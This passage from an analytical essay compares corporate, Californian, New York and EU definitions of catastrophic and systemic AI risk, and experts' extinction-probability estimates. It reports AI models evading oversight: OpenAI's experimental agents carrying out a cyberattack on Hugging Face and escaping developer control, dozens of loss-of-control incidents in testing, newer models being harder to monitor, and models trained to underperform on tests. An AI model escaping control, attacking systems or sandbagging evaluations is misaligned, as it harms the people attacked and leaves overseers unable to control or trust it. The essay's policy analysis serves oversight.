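The four rules may lead to similar decisions, since each allows a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities if it has made the model safe enough. But their labels aren't comparable. If OpenAI and Meta each had a model with the same hacking skills and equally good safeguards, OpenAI could release its model as High, while Meta would have to regrade its own as moderate first. A customer who saw only the labels would think Meta's was safer.

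Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, linked capability thresholds to numbered levels of safeguards. In May 2025 the company applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed those safeguards. OpenAI later took a similar approach when it tightened its controls before it was sure that Astra needed them.

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which applies if the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR, which had access to internal data, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between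 March 2024 and October 2025.

A forecast is enough for Anthropic to cross its threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a better-than-human research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed, so OpenAI could cross it only after the change had begun. Anthropic's statement therefore doesn't mean that Claude has reached the equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Using a forecast gives Anthropic more time to prepare, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

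### The case against self-set thresholds

Critics object that a company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and whether the safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the rules later. It also loses money whenever one of these judgments delays a product. Sam Coggins and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that OpenAI's second framework doesn't guarantee any particular safety practice, partly because the chief executive can approve the release of very dangerous models.

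Past revisions partly support this objection. In 2024, OpenAI graded GPT-4o above low only for persuasion, and the next year it stopped tracking persuasion. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added a clause that lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

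Companies reply that rules for a new technology have to change. OpenAI (2025) calls its framework a "living document", and a company that used only the tests of 2023 would learn very little about a model like Astra. This is a good reason to revise the tests, but a weaker reason to revise what happens when a model fails one, especially once the company has a model that fails.

A related dispute is about the speed of safety reviews. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of preparedness, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests can save time, but his reply doesn't show that they catch as much as the longer reviews did.

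The events of August 2026 are better evidence for the companies' side. OpenAI said publicly that its model Astra might be Critical, paused its largest training run and accepted a large extra cost for monitoring, although its halt clause was voluntary. If the framework had been just for show, the company could have quietly rated Astra High. It is hard to say how much the framework influenced these decisions, since the Hugging Face incident would have put pressure on OpenAI anyway.

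Outside assessors can deal with part of the objection by making it harder for OpenAI to underrate a model. The AI Security Institute and Irregular have tested Astra, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that the company would let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models and safeguards from inside. But the assessors don't choose the thresholds, and under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model.

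The companies' other main reply is about competition. When Anthropic dropped its promise, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its rivals went ahead. This may be true, but it is a reason to bind all developers to the same threshold, because a promise that a company drops when rivals get ahead is least reliable when competition is strongest.

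OpenAI now seems to accept this. It has asked governments for common frameworks and for public institutions that can test models before release. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a further proposal, which would require developers to show at each agreed threshold that their safeguards are adequate before they build more capable systems. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, an area in which Astra did worse than its predecessor. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a company would pass the check.

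## Catastrophic and systemic risk as legal thresholds

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. The state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. New York has adopted the same term, and the European Union uses a broader one, "systemic risk". A model can meet any of these definitions without being a high-risk AI system.

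### California's definition, clause by clause

The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

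- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't specify how likely a harm must be for the risk to count as "material". It is therefore unclear whether the term covers Model B, the hypothetical model with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people, because the disaster would be so large but is so unlikely.

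A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being the only cause. If terrorists killed 60 people with a nerve agent they made using a model's expert advice, the deaths would count, unless the model had only repeated information that was publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

The single-incident rule could exclude some very large harms. If a model that nobody was supervising stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but its developer could argue that these were 200,000 separate incidents. A fall in share prices, however large, doesn't count as property damage.

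The definition's list of causes also has a gap. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack that does $5 billion of damage, the attack may fall outside the definition because a human was overseeing the model. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no such exception. Except in the case of weapons, California legislators seem to have been thinking mainly of models that act alone.

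### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A common estimate for language models is six operations for each parameter and each token, or chunk of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

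This is just under the threshold. But the law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so if the developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on those, the model would be covered.

Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large developers.

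SB 53 does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The company chooses the capability thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while public bodies check their claims. Those checks only partly answer the objection to self-set thresholds, because a company that can be penalized for ignoring its framework may still be able to weaken it openly without penalty.

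### New York's law after its amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, shows that the amendments removed the ban on large developers releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as well as the requirement for an annual independent audit.

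The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same compute and revenue thresholds, as California. The original threshold for critical harm was at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York lowered the casualty threshold and removed the strongest duties that had depended on it.

New York is stricter than California in other respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes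 effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Whether Congress will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. Cooley notes that the White House was urging Congress to pass a pre-emption law in March 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed in the House to pre-empt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

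Senate negotiators had a different plan in September. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Supporters of SB 53 might reasonably accept that exchange, because neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act lets a regulator stop a release.

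Congress does not appear to have passed either draft by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The next Congress may therefore be less willing to override state laws without replacing them.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

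Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. The definition does not set a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

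High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject.

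The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

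Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories must always assess four risks:

1. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
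2. Loss of human control over a model.
3. Help with cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code is therefore broader than California's definition, which covers neither mass manipulation nor discrimination.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires each signatory to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The signatory must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

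Unlike following an official European standard, following the Code doesn't give a company a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and pointed companies to the Code instead.

### Why systemic risk is not high risk

The AI Act classifies models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that someone builds with it. A system isn't high-risk just because its model has systemic risk. For example, a program that uses such a model only to correct grammar isn't high-risk if the company consistently limits it to that use. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its use, even if its model is small, trained only for that task, and far below the threshold for systemic risk.

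The rules on systemic risk and the rules on high-risk systems can both apply to one product. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a large developer's model, the developer must manage the model's systemic risks, and from December 2027 the firm must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The developer's tests for help with nerve agents do not measure whether the tool is fair to older applicants.

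### The figures side by side

OpenAI's definition of severe harm isn't law, but it shows how much the scale of a "catastrophe" varies.

| Law or framework | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York, as first signed | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million |
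| New York, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| EU, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |

An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The difference may matter little for biological weapons, since a model that could help kill 200 people could probably help kill thousands. It matters more for cyberattacks, because many could do $1 billion of damage without approaching $100 billion.

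### Is training compute a good sign of danger?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for fixed thresholds to work. Better data and training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate, which is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet in January 2025 a model built on V3 matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on several math and coding tests.

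Fixed thresholds also become less suitable over time. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and better methods cut that by two-thirds each year. Next year a developer could train a model with the same ability using about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 would no longer apply to it.

Another problem is that these laws count only training compute. A company can get more out of a finished model by giving it longer to reason or running hundreds of copies together. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amendment removed that provision.

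Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds should be used as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, but not to determine which safeguards a model needs. Compute tends to rise with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company can make its model look less capable by training it to do badly on a test, but using less compute usually makes the model perform worse in general.

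Some false alarms are acceptable in a first filter, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold mainly has to do tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is much worse. Defending the threshold as a first filter therefore works better for the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, than for California, where SB 53 gives no official that power. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks.

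By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. These criteria favour a threshold based on compute. A sensible compromise would be to keep that threshold but add a power to designate particular models.

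### The Hugging Face attack and SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face and evaded their developer's control. Both acts are on California's list of causes, but the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The reason is probably the definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which in practice means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count without injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

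This is a serious flaw in a law meant to give early warning, because the state will often learn of a dangerous loss of control only after someone is hurt. New York copied the definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have produced a report either, but its regulator could fix this by adding reporting requirements. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to the August article *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

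On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it missed or ignored signs of their escape in the weeks before the attack.

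Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking for roughly two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court found 1,000 violations by each, the penalties would total $5 million.

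In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI may have violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks and publish summaries of their assessments by the time they release a model. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties.

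### New York and Brussels in late 2026

New York is still setting up its system. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and they have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

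The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Uuk reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

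Besides asking questions, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, require changes, restrict the model or remove it from the EU market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

The Commission may have trouble using these powers in response to the Hugging Face attack, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models were experimental. The Commission could argue that they were early versions of models OpenAI later sold in the EU, but OpenAI could dispute that. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

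In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge EU leaders to follow up the questions with the Commission's stronger powers if necessary. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much compute a company used. Without checks, a provider that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid the presumption of systemic risk by reporting 9 × 10²⁴.

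## What developers mean when they warn of a high risk of catastrophe

SB 53 sets no minimum probability for a catastrophic risk, but some people who build frontier models do estimate the probability of catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A warning like this is about the probability of an event and doesn't classify any system.

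### From the 2023 statement to Coxon's resignation

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the three most cited living scientists in the field. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement gave no probability or date, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

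Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X around 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

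Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's post with a nearly identical one that Jan Leike wrote in 2024 as he was leaving OpenAI. Leike's drew 6.1 million views, and Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. This time, senior colleagues who had kept their jobs agreed in public. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, gave his own estimate, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years" (quoted by the computer scientist Cal Newport).

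### What each figure refers to

People often quote these estimates side by side as "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The table lists some of the statements. Amodei's figure is from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Christiano's is from Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

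| Who | When | Outcome | Time span | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly the next few years | "Could" happen |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member speaking privately | November 2026 | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government exists | One year | 1 in 3, if nobody slows down |

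Amodei's number is larger than Hubinger's, but that doesn't mean Amodei is more worried about extinction. Things could go really badly and most people could still survive, and he didn't specify a time period.

Christiano's figure is closer to a forecast of what AI will be able to do than to a forecast of catastrophe. If an AI that could overthrow the government had a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that AI built within the year overthrows it would be about 7%. Christiano does expect disaster if companies build superintelligence without better alignment. In September he wrote that people would permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die.

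One person's estimates can also vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton, who left Google in 2023, as suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%. More recently he has given a figure of 10% to 20%.

### Why Hubinger can also call today's models low-risk

Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" in the same week, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* He was worried about later systems that could improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control.

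A developer can warn of a high risk of catastrophe and still consider every model now on sale perfectly safe, because the two judgements are about different systems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if built. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance of extinction within the decade, all of it from a system that doesn't exist yet.

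Axios adds that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. The report appeared before the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models temporarily escaped the company's control, though on a far smaller scale.

### What the companies' own risk reports rate

Anthropic publishes reports that rate the risk of catastrophe from its existing models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models the company had deployed by summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers. Anthropic reached nearly the same conclusion about its later model Claude Opus 4.6, but that rating excludes cases in which a human's harmful intentions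 play a central part, such as a terrorist using the model to design a weapon.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, notes that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

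Outsiders have checked parts of these reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

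Readers have to take some of this on trust. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier done a much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

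OpenAI's public documents are harder to compare with these. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses catastrophic and systemic risks. It applies to models released to the public, and to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. But OpenAI's best-known ratings, High and Critical, describe a model's capability before safeguards, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the chance of catastrophe with safeguards in place. One model could deserve both labels, so a reader can't conclude that OpenAI's model is more dangerous just because OpenAI called Astra Critical and Anthropic called its own risk low.

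### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Hubinger's estimate is higher than most researchers', though by less than one might expect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was about humans failing to control AI and this causing the same outcome.

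Those two answers can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts put the questions to different groups, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, but the wording or chance evidently made a big difference. The medians were again 5% and 10% in a larger survey of 2,778 researchers the following year. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

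Superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts.

Brookings reports that in a later poll, from March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with general intelligence. The poll did not cover extinction, and researchers who doubt current methods could still fear the next ones. All four polls came before the escapes and mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, which may have changed many respondents' minds.

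### The argument from tolerable risk

Even people who accept one of these figures may disagree about whether it is "high". One way to decide is to compare it with risks that governments already regulate:

1. The chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years is at least a few percent.
2. The loss would be vast, and nobody could reverse it.
3. Society refuses to tolerate far smaller chances of death from other sources.
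4. Therefore, the risk from AI is intolerably high.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has used 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public. To compare Hubinger's estimate with this limit, we need a yearly figure. If the chance of extinction is 10% over ten years and the same every year, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9:

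1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05% a year

That is about 105 times the British limit. It is also close to the average Briton's yearly chance of dying from any cause, so adding it would roughly double that chance.

The limit for individuals doesn't account for everyone dying at once. Under the same regulator's separate guideline for large accidents, the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. Hubinger's figure for an event that would kill eight billion people is more than 50 times that.

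The least realistic part of this calculation is that it spreads the risk evenly over ten years, because Hubinger thinks today's models are low-risk. If the chance of extinction were 0.01% in each of the next three years and 1.5% in each of the seven after that, the total would still be just over 10%, but the annual risk for the first three years would be exactly at the British limit. The argument is therefore stronger against building superintelligence with today's methods than against using existing models.

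The premise that the loss would be vast and irreversible is hard to dispute for extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from the failure as engineers do after a plane crash. The premise doesn't hold for every outcome that people call doom, so a figure like Amodei's 25% can't simply replace Hubinger's 10% in the argument.

Some would reject the comparison with other risks because AI could bring enormous benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, it would save 30 million lives a year. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which would take about 27 years to offset, even without counting the future generations who would never be born. If the chance were 1%, it would take less than three years.

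That is a serious reason to want the technology, but it doesn't settle who may accept the risk. A patient can accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation that might cure her, whereas nobody has asked the eight billion people AI companies would put at risk. The British limit is also meant for activities that benefit society, so the regulator has already allowed for ordinary benefits. Defenders of AI would have to show that its benefits are exceptional and that there is no safer way to get them.

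### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies, as insurers do, or with a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. AI has never caused an extinction, and no theory predicts when it would. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how well they judge events that have never happened.

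Hinton seems to agree with much of this. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The highest estimate Axios lists is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. GDN Online notes that Hubinger didn't explain how AI might kill everyone.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls it useless to estimate the probability of annihilation. He also distrusts forecasts from people inside the leading companies, because he thinks they work in an almost religious atmosphere that distorts their judgement. They expect AI to speed up its own development until nobody can follow it. Lambert thinks that they underrate the human bottlenecks in building models and that AI will remain much better at some things than others. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.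 This is some evidence against him, although a doubling of the rate of improvement is far from a runaway process.

But Lambert also writes that the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. That is also an estimate, with no more data behind it than Hubinger's, and nobody can know that it is right if the probability is unknowable.

The argument also works with a probability much lower than 10%. The British limit is about 0.1% over ten years, or 1 in 10,000 a year, so a critic has to believe that the chance of extinction is lower than that. Spread evenly up to 2100, the AI experts' 3% in the 2022 tournament is about 1 in 2,600 a year, roughly four times the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit. The conclusion depends on which group is right, and the superforecasters' success with elections and wars may not extend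 to forecasting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should take "105 times the limit" as a measurement, but that isn't a reason for governments to ignore the risk. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in Britain has to show that the reactor is safe enough, and can't get a licence by pointing out that nobody knows the odds of an accident. If the same rule applied to superintelligence, uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe would be a reason to delay its development.

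### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports a common suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that only large companies could afford. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Hubinger wrote his post.

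This explanation fits some warnings better than others. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon quit two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. Hubinger still works there and may well have profited from the share sale, but telling investors that your employer has no plan for controlling its future product is a poor way to promote the company. Warnings can also bring rules that the companies don't want. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

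People other than the companies' leaders and shareholders have also raised the alarm. Nolan mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for ways to slow automated AI development. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement about the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Both authors write for the Center's own newsletter, so they are hardly neutral, but most of the signatories had nothing to gain from a higher share price.

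Developers' self-interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people without a stake, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. It may distort their behaviour more than their estimates of risk. Marks writes that developers keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. For a company with this fear, a higher risk of catastrophe is a reason to go faster, because it becomes more important to build the technology before those competitors do.

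### Whether they crowd out present harms

Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do along the way. If he is right, believing in extinction risk could make a company more careless about fraud, lost jobs or a biased hiring program.

That would be a serious fault in the company, but it has no bearing on whether the chance of extinction is 10%. Some evidence also suggests that the warnings don't distract the public. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They didn't test how the warnings affect legislators' time or research budgets, which are more limited than people's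 capacity to worry.

Lambert's concern is different. He worries that a debate between people who expect extinction and people who dismiss all talk of danger leaves little room to discuss less extreme disasters, such as an attack on a power grid. He thinks those are likely enough to deserve attention, and he blames AI companies for not watching their models closely enough. On monitoring, he and Coxon want some of the same things. Requiring developers to report every escape, even a harmless one, would help prevent an attack on a power grid and give forecasters better evidence about whether people are losing control of AI.

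## The same AI system judged under each definition

A forecast of catastrophe doesn't classify any particular system. The other definitions do, and they often disagree about the same one. Consider four invented systems:

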